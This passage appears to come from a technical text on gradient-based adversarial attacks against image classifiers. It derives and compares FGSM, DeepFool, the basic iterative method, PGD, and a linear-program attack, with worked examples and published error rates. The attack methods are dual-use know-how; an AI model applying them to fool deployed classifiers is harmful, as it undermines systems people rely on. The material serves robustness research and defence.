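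Lyu and colleagues derive all three from one formula, which covers every Lp norm with p above 1 (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes). Each pixel moves in the direction of its gradient's sign, by an amount proportional to the absolute gradient entry raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For p = 2 the power is 1, which gives the normalised gradient. As p grows, the power approaches 0, all pixels move equally, and the formula becomes FGSM. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the change concentrates on the pixel with the largest absolute gradient entry. Their printed formula for this limit leaves out the absolute value and the sign. Taken literally, it would pick the wrong pixel whenever the entry with the largest absolute value is negative. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) reach the same general formula in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*,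 applied to the gap between the predicted class's score and the highest other score.

Two variants have easily confused names. Kurakin and colleagues call the L2 attack "fast grad L2" and credit it to Miyato and colleagues. They also tried a "fast grad L-infinity", which divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry and so keeps the proportions between pixels. This stays within the L-infinity budget but does not use all of it. In the example above, it gives (0.1, −0.05, 0.033) and a predicted rise of 0.82, compared with 1.1 for FGSM.

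### Using the raw gradient

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, proposed the "fast gradient value" method, which uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. They argued that to raise the loss with little distortion, an attacker should change pixels with large gradients more than others. Their procedure depends only on the gradient's direction, so it perturbs the image in the same direction as the L2 attack.

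However, they chose the step length differently. Their procedure moves along the gradient in growing steps until the label changes, then uses a binary search within the last step to find the shortest perturbation that works. It still computes only one gradient, but needs a forward pass for every length it tries. They ran the same search along the sign direction, so both attacks in their comparison use the smallest successful step found instead of a fixed ε.

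Their illustrations include a handwritten 9 that the small network LeNet classified, and a goldfish that two ImageNet networks classified. To measure how similar each altered image looked to the original, they aligned the two and computed a score, PASS, which is 1 for identical images.

| Image and network | Direction | PASS | L2 norm per pixel | Largest change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
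| Digit, LeNet | sign | 0.727 | 0.990 | 13 |
| Digit, LeNet | raw gradient | 0.979 | 0.196 | 22 |
| Goldfish, ResNet-152 | sign | 0.917 | 0.031 | 4 |
| Goldfish, ResNet-152 | raw gradient | 0.983 | 0.012 | 17 |
| Goldfish, GoogLeNet | sign | 0.341 | 0.162 | 21 |
| Goldfish, GoogLeNet | raw gradient | 0.663 | 0.089 | 120 |

In each pair, the sign direction has the smaller maximum pixel change and the raw gradient has the smaller L2 norm, as the derivation predicts. The raw gradient also gives the better similarity score, because the sign step alters the whole background as much as the object. These results come from single images, but Rozsa and colleagues found the same pattern in maximum change and similarity score across three LeNets on MNIST. They counted both attacks on GoogLeNet as failures because the altered goldfish differed too visibly from the original.

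Goodfellow and colleagues report that rotating the image vector by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produces adversarial examples, so taking the sign is not essential to attacking a network with one gradient.

### Where one step is exact

For logistic regression, the two-class linear classifier of the first example, FGSM finds the best possible perturbation within the budget. To prove this, let the label y be 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and define the margin as s = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ).

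1. The loss depends on the image only through s, and falls as s rises. The perturbation that maximises the loss is therefore the one that minimises s.
2. A perturbation r changes s by y(w·r). With no pixel changing by more than ε, this can lower s by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The perturbation r = −εy · sign(w) reaches that limit.
3. The input gradient of the loss is −yw times a positive number. Its sign is −y · sign(w), so the FGSM step is exactly the perturbation in step 2.

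Step 2 is an instance of Hölder's inequality, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) use for the same purpose in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, prove the result for any convex loss that never increases with the margin. They add that further gradient steps are pointless with a linear model because the first already gives the solution. The L2 version is exact for the same reason, and *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) lists both solutions for the logistic and exponential losses.

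FGSM is exact here, even though the tangent predicts the loss badly, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient, and those are correct everywhere. In the example with a logit of 2, the loss starts at 0.13 and the tangent predicts that the attack will raise it to 0.59. A two-class model changes its answer at a loss of 0.69, so the tangent predicts that the attack will fail. The actual loss after the attack is 2.06.

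Because FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a failed attack certifies that no perturbation within the budget can succeed.

The proof leaves out the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1. In the L-infinity attack, each pixel still has its own range, though a shorter one, so clipping the FGSM step at 0 and 1 gives the best permitted perturbation. Clipping is not enough for the L2 and L1 attacks, where budget that one pixel cannot use could go to another. The limits can matter a great deal on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white and can move in only one direction. If half of the 784 pixels in the example cannot move the way the attack requires, the logit falls by 1.96 instead of 3.92, leaving it at 0.04, and the classifier is still barely correct.

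With more than two classes, the one-step sign attack is no longer exact, even for a linear model. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then the probability-weighted average of the classes' weight vectors, minus the true class's weight vector. The probabilities change as the image changes, so the gradient's signs can change too. An exact attack still exists because the gap between the scores of any one wrong class and the true class is linear in the input. The attacker can compute the best perturbation for each wrong class separately and check whether any of them works.

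### Which step fails for a deep network

In a deep network the margin is not a linear function of the image, so step 2 of the proof does not hold. The change in the margin is the integral of its slope along the path from x to x + r. FGSM uses the gradient at x for the whole path, which is exact for a linear model, but in a deep network the gradient can change from point to point. Raghunathan and colleagues distinguish FGSM from a guarantee on this basis. A guaranteed limit on the damage requires the largest gradient anywhere within the budget, which is intractable to find in general.

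*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) states that, for Lp norms, the best perturbation r satisfies the one-step formula with the gradient taken at x + r instead of x. Because r appears on both sides, evaluating the formula once does not solve it. FGSM amounts to a first guess that sets r = 0 on the right-hand side.

FGSM assumes the loss is linear in the perturbation, so a single ReLU can make it lower the loss it is meant to raise. Suppose an image has one pixel and a perturbation r changes the loss by r − 3·max(0, r − 0.1). The loss rises with slope 1 until r = 0.1 and then falls with slope −2. If the perturbation can be at most 0.25, FGSM takes the full step because the slope at r = 0 is positive, and this lowers the loss by 0.2. A step of 0.1 would have raised it by 0.1.

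With many pixels, however, the attack can still work when a large share of the signs are wrong. In the 784-pixel example, each wrong sign cancels a right one, and the logit still falls from 2 to below 0 if slightly more than three quarters of the signs are right. FGSM can therefore fool a network whose gradient changes considerably within the budget, as long as most of the gradient's signs stay the same.

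The linear approximation is good in any smooth model when the budget ε is very small. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step and the normalised gradient step fall short of the best attainable loss by O(ε²), the same order as the approximation's error. The proof does not establish how small ε must be.

### One gradient and no search

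Crafting an adversarial example with FGSM takes one forward pass, one backward pass and an addition, whereas the L-BFGS search in the earlier example could take 3,150 iterations for one image. FGSM has no penalty weight to tune, because ε is given in advance, and no step length to choose, because the best step on a linear function always uses the whole budget. It uses only the signs of the gradient entries, so multiplying the loss by a thousand changes nothing, provided the computed gradient has not shrunk to zero.

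Goodfellow and colleagues wanted this speed mainly for training, where a network needs new adversarial examples at every step. Lyu and colleagues estimate that a straightforward implementation roughly doubles training time.

The attack uses its full budget ε even when a smaller perturbation would succeed. In the two-class example, the absolute weights sum to 15.68, so an ε of 2/15.68, or about 0.13, would have brought the logit to zero. The budget of 0.25 was almost twice that. Balda and colleagues derive the same ratio, the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient, as the size of the smallest perturbation that can succeed against a linearised classifier. Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM as designed to be fast, not to produce very close adversarial examples.

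FGSM also does not check whether it has succeeded. With ε = 0.1, the logit in the example would fall only to 0.43 and the label would not change, but FGSM would still return the altered image. Kurakin and colleagues therefore call the output of an attack a "candidate" adversarial image until the network has misclassified it. Checking takes one more forward pass. If the attack failed, the attacker can try a larger ε in the same direction without computing a new gradient, but a larger step does not always work better.

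Results on ImageNet show that a larger perturbation budget can help an attack very little. Kurakin and colleagues used the one-step attack towards the least likely class on a normally trained Inception v3 network that classified 78.4% of the unmodified images correctly.

| ε, in steps of 1/255 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

Under an ideal attack, accuracy could never rise with ε, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16. The rise at the end of the table means the long step went past adversarial examples closer to the image. Ordinary FGSM, which steps away from the true label, produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32.

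### The first error rates

Goodfellow and colleagues reported FGSM error rates for several normally trained models, including the four in the table. Confidence is the average probability each model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Model and data | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Shallow softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
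| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Logistic regression had misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. It is also the one model in the table for which FGSM is exact. The shallow softmax classifier is linear up to its final step but has ten classes. The maxout networks are deep. On MNIST, the maxout network classified about a tenth of the altered digits correctly, but it made its mistakes with higher confidence than the shallow classifier did.

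The linear argument starts from changes too small for an image file to record, but the ε of 0.25 used on MNIST is 64 times the smallest brightness step. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this value by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially mean "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should be robust to changes of this size, and that people can still read the digits. The formula as written does not limit pixel values to the valid range, so it can push a black pixel to −0.25. The ε of 0.1 used on CIFAR-10 applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with 0.1 on a scale from black to white.

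Only their demonstration on an ImageNet photograph keeps to the original premise. A perturbation with an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the scale GoogLeNet uses internally, changed the network's label. But they show this for only one image and give no error rate for ImageNet.

FGSM's perturbations on MNIST were also larger than those of the 2013 attack. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 norm of 7. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a small sigmoid network on every training digit with an average L2 norm of about 1.6. FGSM's perturbation was about four times as large, yet it left a tenth of the maxout network's answers correct. This is not a controlled comparison, because the networks differ and FGSM does not try to keep the L2 norm small.

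## Attacks that linearise again at every step

FGSM uses one tangent for the whole perturbation, whereas DeepFool, the basic iterative method and PGD compute a new one at every step.

At each step, these three attacks replace the network's scores or its loss with a linear function and solve the resulting problem exactly. Kurakin and colleagues write that iterative attacks "typically do not rely on any approximation of the model", which is true only in the sense that no single approximation has to hold over the whole budget. Iterating is therefore a separate choice from linearising. Balda and colleagues treat them separately, deriving FGSM and all three iterative attacks from one linearised problem and listing iteration and a random starting point as options.

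### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to find the smallest perturbation that changes a network's label, usually in the L2 norm. They begin with a linear classifier for two classes, whose label depends on the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface where f is zero, called a hyperplane. The shortest path from an image to a hyperplane is perpendicular to it, so the smallest perturbation is

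r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. This moves the image exactly onto the boundary, a step known as a projection.

In a deep network f is curved and there is no fixed w. DeepFool uses the gradient of f at the current image instead, and repeats:

1. Compute f and its gradient at the current image.
2. Move to the nearest point where the linearised f is zero.
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, go back to step 1 from the new image.

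For example, suppose an "image" has two pixels with no limits on their values, and f = x₁² + x₂ − 1. The attack starts at (2, 1), where f is 4, and tries to make f negative. The gradient is (2x₁, 1), or (4, 1) at the start, so the first estimate of the distance to the boundary is 4/√17, about 0.97.

| Steps taken | Point | f | Estimated distance still to go | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
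| 0 | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.06, 0.76) | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.60) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.34 |
| 3 | (0.66, 0.56) | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.41 |

The first estimate is too short because f is steep at the start and flattens toward the boundary. A single linear step would have left f at 0.89 and the label unchanged. After three steps, the attack has practically reached the boundary, at a distance of 1.41.

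The perturbed input has not crossed the boundary, however. The graph of this f lies above all its tangent planes, so every step stops slightly short, and f would stay positive however many steps the attack took. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the example, this overshoot lowers f to −0.04 and lengthens the perturbation to 1.44.

With one pixel, DeepFool moves x to x − f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. The rapid fall of f in the table, from 0.89 to 0.12 to 0.003, is typical of Newton's method. With many pixels, f is zero at infinitely many points, and DeepFool takes the shortest step that makes the linearised f zero. Optimisation researchers call this version the normal flow method.

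### Why DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point

The nearest boundary point in the example is (0.84, 0.30), at a distance of 1.36. DeepFool misses it because it takes the shortest step from each current point without minimising the total perturbation. The first step goes mostly along x₁, where f is steepest at (2, 1). Later steps turn towards x₂ but do not undo the first one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the procedure greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

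A later paper with one of the same authors examined how far DeepFool falls short on real networks. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, prove that the two-class version converges to the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient neither vanishes nor changes too quickly. Their proof does not say that it converges to the nearest boundary point. The smallest perturbation has to meet two conditions, and they tested DeepFool's perturbations for both:

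- **It ends on the boundary.** Shrinking it even slightly should restore the original label. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the share of fooled images dropped sharply only when they had shrunk DeepFool's perturbations by about 10%, so many were longer than necessary.
- **It meets the boundary at a right angle.** DeepFool's perturbations often did not. In the two-pixel example, the perturbation is 19 degrees off.

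SuperDeepFool adds a correction to DeepFool. Once DeepFool has reached the boundary, SuperDeepFool computes the gradient there and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it. This usually moves the image off the boundary again, so DeepFool resumes from the new point. In the example, one correction and two more DeepFool steps reduce the distance from 1.41 to 1.37. On a CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool lowered the median L2 norm of the perturbation from 0.15 to 0.10, but needed 32 gradients instead of 14.

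The FAB attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also linearises the boundary repeatedly, but pulls each step back towards the original image. This pull improved its results on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks. FAB can also restart from random points half as far from the original image as the best adversarial example found so far.

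### More than two classes

With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary between the original class and each wrong class. The estimate is the gap between the two classes' scores, divided by the norm of the gap's gradient. DeepFool steps towards the boundary with the smallest estimate, and chooses the boundary again at every iteration.

DeepFool moves towards the class with the nearest estimated boundary, which is not always the class with the second-highest score. Suppose a photograph's label is "cat", and the score for "dog" is 2 lower and the score for "fox" 3 lower. If the gradient of the gap has norm 4 for "dog" and 10 for "fox", the estimated distances are 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/10 = 0.3, so DeepFool moves towards "fox". For a linear classifier, this rule gives the smallest L2 perturbation exactly, for any number of classes.

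DeepFool also works with other norms. In the L-infinity norm, it moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, as FGSM does. But FGSM takes its step length from the budget, whereas DeepFool computes the length that should just reach the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations to fool a network.

### The basic iterative method

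Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept the fixed budget of FGSM and repeated its step. Their "basic iterative method" starts from the original image and computes

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the input gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ, and α is the step size. Clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. If ε is 8 brightness steps, for example, a pixel that started at 250 has to stay between 242 and 255.

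"Adversarial examples in the physical world" uses a step size of one brightness level and runs the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, a rule chosen by trial. For ε = 16 this gives 20 iterations, so a pixel can move in the wrong direction twice and still end up 16 levels from where it began.

Each iteration solves a linear problem exactly. The solution remains optimal after clipping, as it does for FGSM on a linear model, because each pixel still has its own permitted interval.

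A targeted version steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. In their later ImageNet study, Kurakin and colleagues measured the accuracy of a normally trained Inception v3 network under attack. The first row of the table shows the one-step attack from the previous section.

| ε, in steps of 1/255 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
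| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Iteration greatly strengthened the targeted attack, which lowered accuracy almost to zero at the larger budgets. The untargeted version left a quarter of the images correctly classified at ε = 16. The targeted results show that nearly all of these images have an adversarial example within the same budget, which the untargeted attack failed to find.

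### Why short steps help

In the earlier table of tangents, the cost function was 2h − h², and a single step of 0.5 gave an error of 0.25. Five steps of 0.1, each with a new tangent, give an error of 0.01 each, or 0.05 in total. The error grows with the square of the step length, so when any distance is split into five equal steps, each step has 1/25 of the single-step error and the total is one fifth of it, as long as the curvature stays about the same.

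Short steps also let an attack reverse direction. In the earlier example of a single ReLU, the loss rose until r = 0.1 and then fell twice as fast, so FGSM's full step of 0.25 lowered it by 0.2. An attack with steps of 0.04 moves to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, where the slope is negative, and then alternates between 0.08 and 0.12. The loss at these two points is 0.08 and 0.06 higher than at the start, compared with 0.1 higher at the peak.

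An iterative attack needs the linear approximation to hold only over a single step. It also needs the gradients to lead to a high loss, which short steps do not ensure. An attack that follows the gradient uphill can stop at a local maximum of the loss, even if a much higher one exists within the perturbation budget.

### PGD and random starts

Mądry and colleagues addressed local maxima experimentally. They pointed out that the basic iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method in constrained optimisation. "Projected" means that after each step the attack returns to the nearest point within the budget. Under an L-infinity budget, this is the clipping described above. Under an L2 budget, the attack shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The word "descent" comes from treating the attack as minimising the negative of the loss.

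Their version of PGD starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, so an attacker can run it many times and keep the best result. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, describes the random start as optional. Without it, the attack is the basic iterative method.

A random start can also help when the gradient at the original image is misleading. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the loss is generally less smooth near the data points, and recommends a small random step before linearising. Against one adversarially trained network, a random step followed by one gradient step worked better than two gradient steps, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image.

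To find out how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both normally trained networks and networks trained on PGD examples. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers.

The runs ended at different points, though. These end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. The budget region therefore contains many separate maxima with similar loss values.

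Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher maxima than PGD does. Their runs support this, but they all used the same kind of search, so they are weak evidence about maxima that this search cannot reach. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima may exist.

Restarts also lowered accuracy, even though the losses were similar. On an MNIST network trained to resist PGD, accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under one run of PGD with 40 steps. It fell to 90.4% with 20 restarts, and to 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps each. A small difference in loss can change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary, and an attacker with 20 attempts needs only one to succeed.

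Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single linearisation would have predicted that they lower the loss. The agreement between perturbation and gradient also weakened as perturbations grew. For small ε, however, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD.

### Whether iterative examples transfer worse

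Iterative attacks fool the network they target more often than FGSM does, but Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM examples fool other networks more often. They concluded that one-step attacks are the best choice for an attacker who cannot access the target. They tested four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initialisations, a third with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 images on each network with ε = 16 and tested them on the other three.

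They measured transfer with the transfer rate, which includes only examples that fooled the network they were made for, and the plain error rate, which includes every altered image. The table shows their results averaged over the four attacked networks and the twelve pairs of different networks.

| Attack | Error of the attacked network | Transfer rate to other networks | Plain error rate of other networks |
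|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative method | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative, least likely class | over 99% | 12% | 31% |

FGSM is far ahead of the basic iterative method in transfer rate, but leads by only five percentage points in plain error rate. This may be partly because the transfer rate is measured on a different set of images for each attack. FGSM fools the attacked network on fewer images, and these are probably the easier ones, which other networks also tend to get wrong. The plain error rate is also flawed, because it includes images that the networks misclassify without any attack, about 22% of the total.

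FGSM keeps its advantage under a stricter definition of error. If an error counts only when the true class is missing from a network's top five predictions, the plain error rates average 26% for FGSM and 17% for the basic iterative method. The examples aimed at the least likely class transfer poorly by every measure.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to the weights of the attacked network. Their earlier experiment with printed images fits this idea. They printed adversarial images that the network had confidently misclassified, then photographed the prints with a phone. At ε = 16, photographing restored the correct label for 5% of the FGSM images, 60% of the basic iterative images and 87.5% of the images aimed at the least likely class. The perturbations from repeated steps were finer and depended more on exact pixel values.

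*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives a theoretical version of the overfitting explanation. It compares one long step with many short steps of the same total length. The short steps put more weight on the directions in which the attacked network's loss curves most, and produce perturbations whose effect depends more on interactions between pixels.

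Later experiments confirm the finding for plain iteration, but not for iterative attacks in general. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other normally trained networks and five defences. The budget was 16/255, and most of the iterative attacks took ten steps. The last column averages the results over the twelve targets.

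| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on the twelve others |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 65.4% |

The basic iterative method again transfers worse than FGSM. The momentum version adds each new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total of the earlier ones, and steps in the direction of the total's sign. This keeps the direction steadier from step to step, which is enough to make the attack transfer better than FGSM. Variance tuning corrects each gradient with the average gradient at nearby points. GRA also uses gradients near the current image, and its examples transfer more than twice as well as FGSM's.

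Another remedy is to attack several networks at once. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) found that multi-step examples made this way transfer rather easily. Kurakin and colleagues' advice to use one-step attacks therefore holds only in comparison with plain iteration against a single network.

### Searching inside one exact linear piece

The attacks described so far use a linear approximation and recompute it at each step to limit its error. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) instead restrict the search to a region where the linear description is exact. For a ReLU network, this is the region around an image where the same units stay active. Each unit defines one linear inequality, so the region is convex.

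Within the region, a linear program can find the closest adversarial example. This is a type of optimisation problem, with a linear objective and linear constraints, that standard software solves exactly. Bastani and colleagues minimise the largest change to any pixel, subject to two conditions:

- Every ReLU unit stays in the state it has for the original image.
- The score of the target label is at least as high as every other score.

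For speed, they consider only one target, the label with the second-highest score.

Solving the whole program at once took more than two minutes per image. The method therefore leaves out the inequalities at first, solves the smaller problem and adds only the inequalities that the solution violates. Repeating this until no violations remained gave the same answer in about 1.5 seconds. These iterations all use the same linearisation, whereas DeepFool and PGD compute a new one at every step.

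On LeNet, a small MNIST network with 99.08% accuracy, the linear program found an adversarial example within 20 of 255 brightness steps for 7.15% of the test digits, compared with 1.32% for the L-BFGS attack. The two attacks took about the same time per image. FGSM with the same budget succeeded on one of the 10,000 test digits.

The comparison may favour the linear program because it minimises the L-infinity norm, which is also used to measure success. Bastani and colleagues describe the L-BFGS attack as penalising the L-infinity norm too, but Szegedy and colleagues used the L2 norm. If Tabacof and Valle's software, which was used for the comparison, also used L2, the L-BFGS attack was penalising a different norm from the one used to judge it.

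The result for FGSM is harder to attribute to the norm, since FGSM is also an L-infinity attack. The linear program found adversarial examples for about 700 digits within both the budget and the original linear piece. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget and may leave that piece, and outside it the initial gradient no longer describes the network.

On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the linear program found adversarial examples for 61.5% of the test images, with an average change of only 2.8 brightness steps, and took 10 to 15 seconds per image. These percentages are lower bounds on how often the networks are vulnerable, because the method searches only the original piece and tries only one target label.

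Bastani and colleagues also used both attacks to generate extra training data for LeNet. Two rounds of further training on L-BFGS examples reduced the L-BFGS attack's success rate from 1.32% to 0.99% of test digits, but the linear program still succeeded on 6.97%, almost as many as before. Training on the linear program's examples lowered its success rate to 5.03%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that a network can overfit to one attack, so measuring robustness with the attack used in training can be misleading.

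The table compares the attacks by what they treat as linear.

| Attack | What it treats as linear | Over what distance | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS attack | nothing, since it estimates curvature | not applicable | when the search over c ends |
| FGSM | the loss | the whole budget ε | after one step |
| DeepFool | the gaps between class scores | from the current image to the nearest estimated boundary | when the label changes |
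| Basic iterative method | the loss | one step of size α | after a set number of steps |
| PGD | the loss | one step of size α, from a random start | after a set number of steps and restarts |
| Linear program of Bastani and colleagues | the class scores, which are exactly linear there | to the edge of the original linear piece | when the solution violates no constraint |

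## What each attack needs from the cost function

An attack that linearises the cost depends on the quality of the gradient it computes. FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD usually use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The size and accuracy of this gradient depend on how confident the network is.

### The gradient as a weighted sum

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i, pᵢ for its probability, and ∇zᵢ for the gradient of that logit with respect to the image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a label y as

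∇J = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over all classes except y. The probabilities of those classes add up to 1 − p_y, so the same gradient is also

∇J = Σ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

Each term is the direction that raises class i relative to y, weighted by the probability of class i. The weights sum to 1 − p_y.

In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and fox were 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights add up to 0.33 for the label "cat" and 0.91 for the label "fox". Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves every predicted label unchanged, but the total weight falls to 0.000045 for "cat" and rises almost to 1 for "fox".

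### Untargeted and targeted attacks lose the gradient at opposite ends

An untargeted attack uses the loss for the true label. If the network gives that label a high probability, the total weight is smallest at the original image and grows as the attack lowers that probability. A targeted attack uses the loss for a label that usually has a low probability at first, so its gradient starts with nearly full weight and shrinks once the network gives the target a high probability.

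| Attack | Total weight at the original image | Total weight well past the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | near 0 | near 1 |
| Targeted | near 1 | near 0 |

The original FGSM is untargeted and computes its only gradient at the original image, where the weight is smallest. The L-BFGS attack is targeted, so its gradient is strong at the start. The gradient fades as the target class becomes more probable, but this does little harm because the attack's distance term keeps the image close to the boundary. At the boundary the target ties with another class, so its probability is at most one half and the total weight is at least one half. Fading matters more when an attacker wants the network to give the target label with high confidence.

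Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find the same division in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, which analyzes rounding errors. The most important coefficient shrinks as the network becomes more confident, both before an untargeted attack succeeds and after a targeted one does. Their experiments cover only untargeted attacks.

### What taking the sign repairs

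When the total weight is 0.000045, an attack that multiplied the raw gradient by a fixed number would hardly change the image. Taking the sign of the gradient fixes this, as does rescaling the gradient to a fixed length in an L2 attack.

Neither remedy helps if rounding has already changed the gradient's direction. Suppose there are two classes, the true class's logit is 18 higher than the other's, and the computer uses single precision, which stores about seven significant digits.

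1. The exponential of −18 is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the true class's probability is 1/(1 + 1.5 × 10⁻⁸).
2. Single-precision numbers near 1 are too widely spaced to hold this value. The computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the coefficient 1 − p_y becomes 0.
3. The wrong class's probability is also about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The computer stores it accurately, because single-precision numbers near zero are very closely spaced.

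Because the true-class term has vanished, the computed gradient is a tiny multiple of the wrong class's logit gradient alone, when it should be a tiny multiple of the difference between the two logit gradients. Taking the sign turns this incorrect vector into a full-sized step. The next table shows the effect on three pixels.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the true class's logit | 3 | −2 | 1 |
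| Gradient of the wrong class's logit | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Wrong minus true | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct step | darker | brighter | brighter |
| Computed step | brighter | darker | brighter |

If the logits are linear and ε is 0.1, the correct step narrows the gap between the classes by 0.4. The computed step widens it by 0.2, so the attack makes the network more confident in the right answer.

The error is harmless if the two logit gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the computed signs are still correct. Subtracting the logit gradients before multiplying by the probability also avoids the error. In single precision, the true-class term disappears at a gap of about 16.6.

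At a much larger gap, the other term disappears too. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put this limit at 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision. Beyond it, the whole gradient is exactly zero, so FGSM returns the original image. Yu and Xu tested all three precisions on one defended CIFAR-10 network. Higher precision raised the gap at which the attack failed, but otherwise hardly changed the measured robustness.

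### Three regions of confidence

In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) state a theorem about how the cross-entropy gradient changes during an attack with target class t. They divide images into three regions by the network's highest probability, with 0.9 as the threshold.

| Region | Condition | Approximate gradient of the loss for t |
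|---|---|---|
| D₁ | some other class r has a probability of at least 0.9 | ∇z_r − ∇z_t |
| D₂ | no class reaches 0.9 | Σ βₘ(∇zₘ − ∇z_t), with weights adding up to less than 1 |
| D₃ | the target has a probability of at least 0.9 | 0 |

The proof starts from the weighted sum above. In D₁ the exponential of z_r is far larger than all the others, so class r has nearly all the weight. In D₃ the target's exponential dominates, so the other classes have almost no weight. In D₂ the weights βₘ are the probabilities of the other classes.

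Ozbulak and colleagues write these results as limits, but the expressions for D₁ and D₃ are approximations. The formula for D₂ is exact in all three regions. For example, when the target's probability is 0.9, the weights still add up to 0.1, and the gradient approaches zero only deeper inside D₃.

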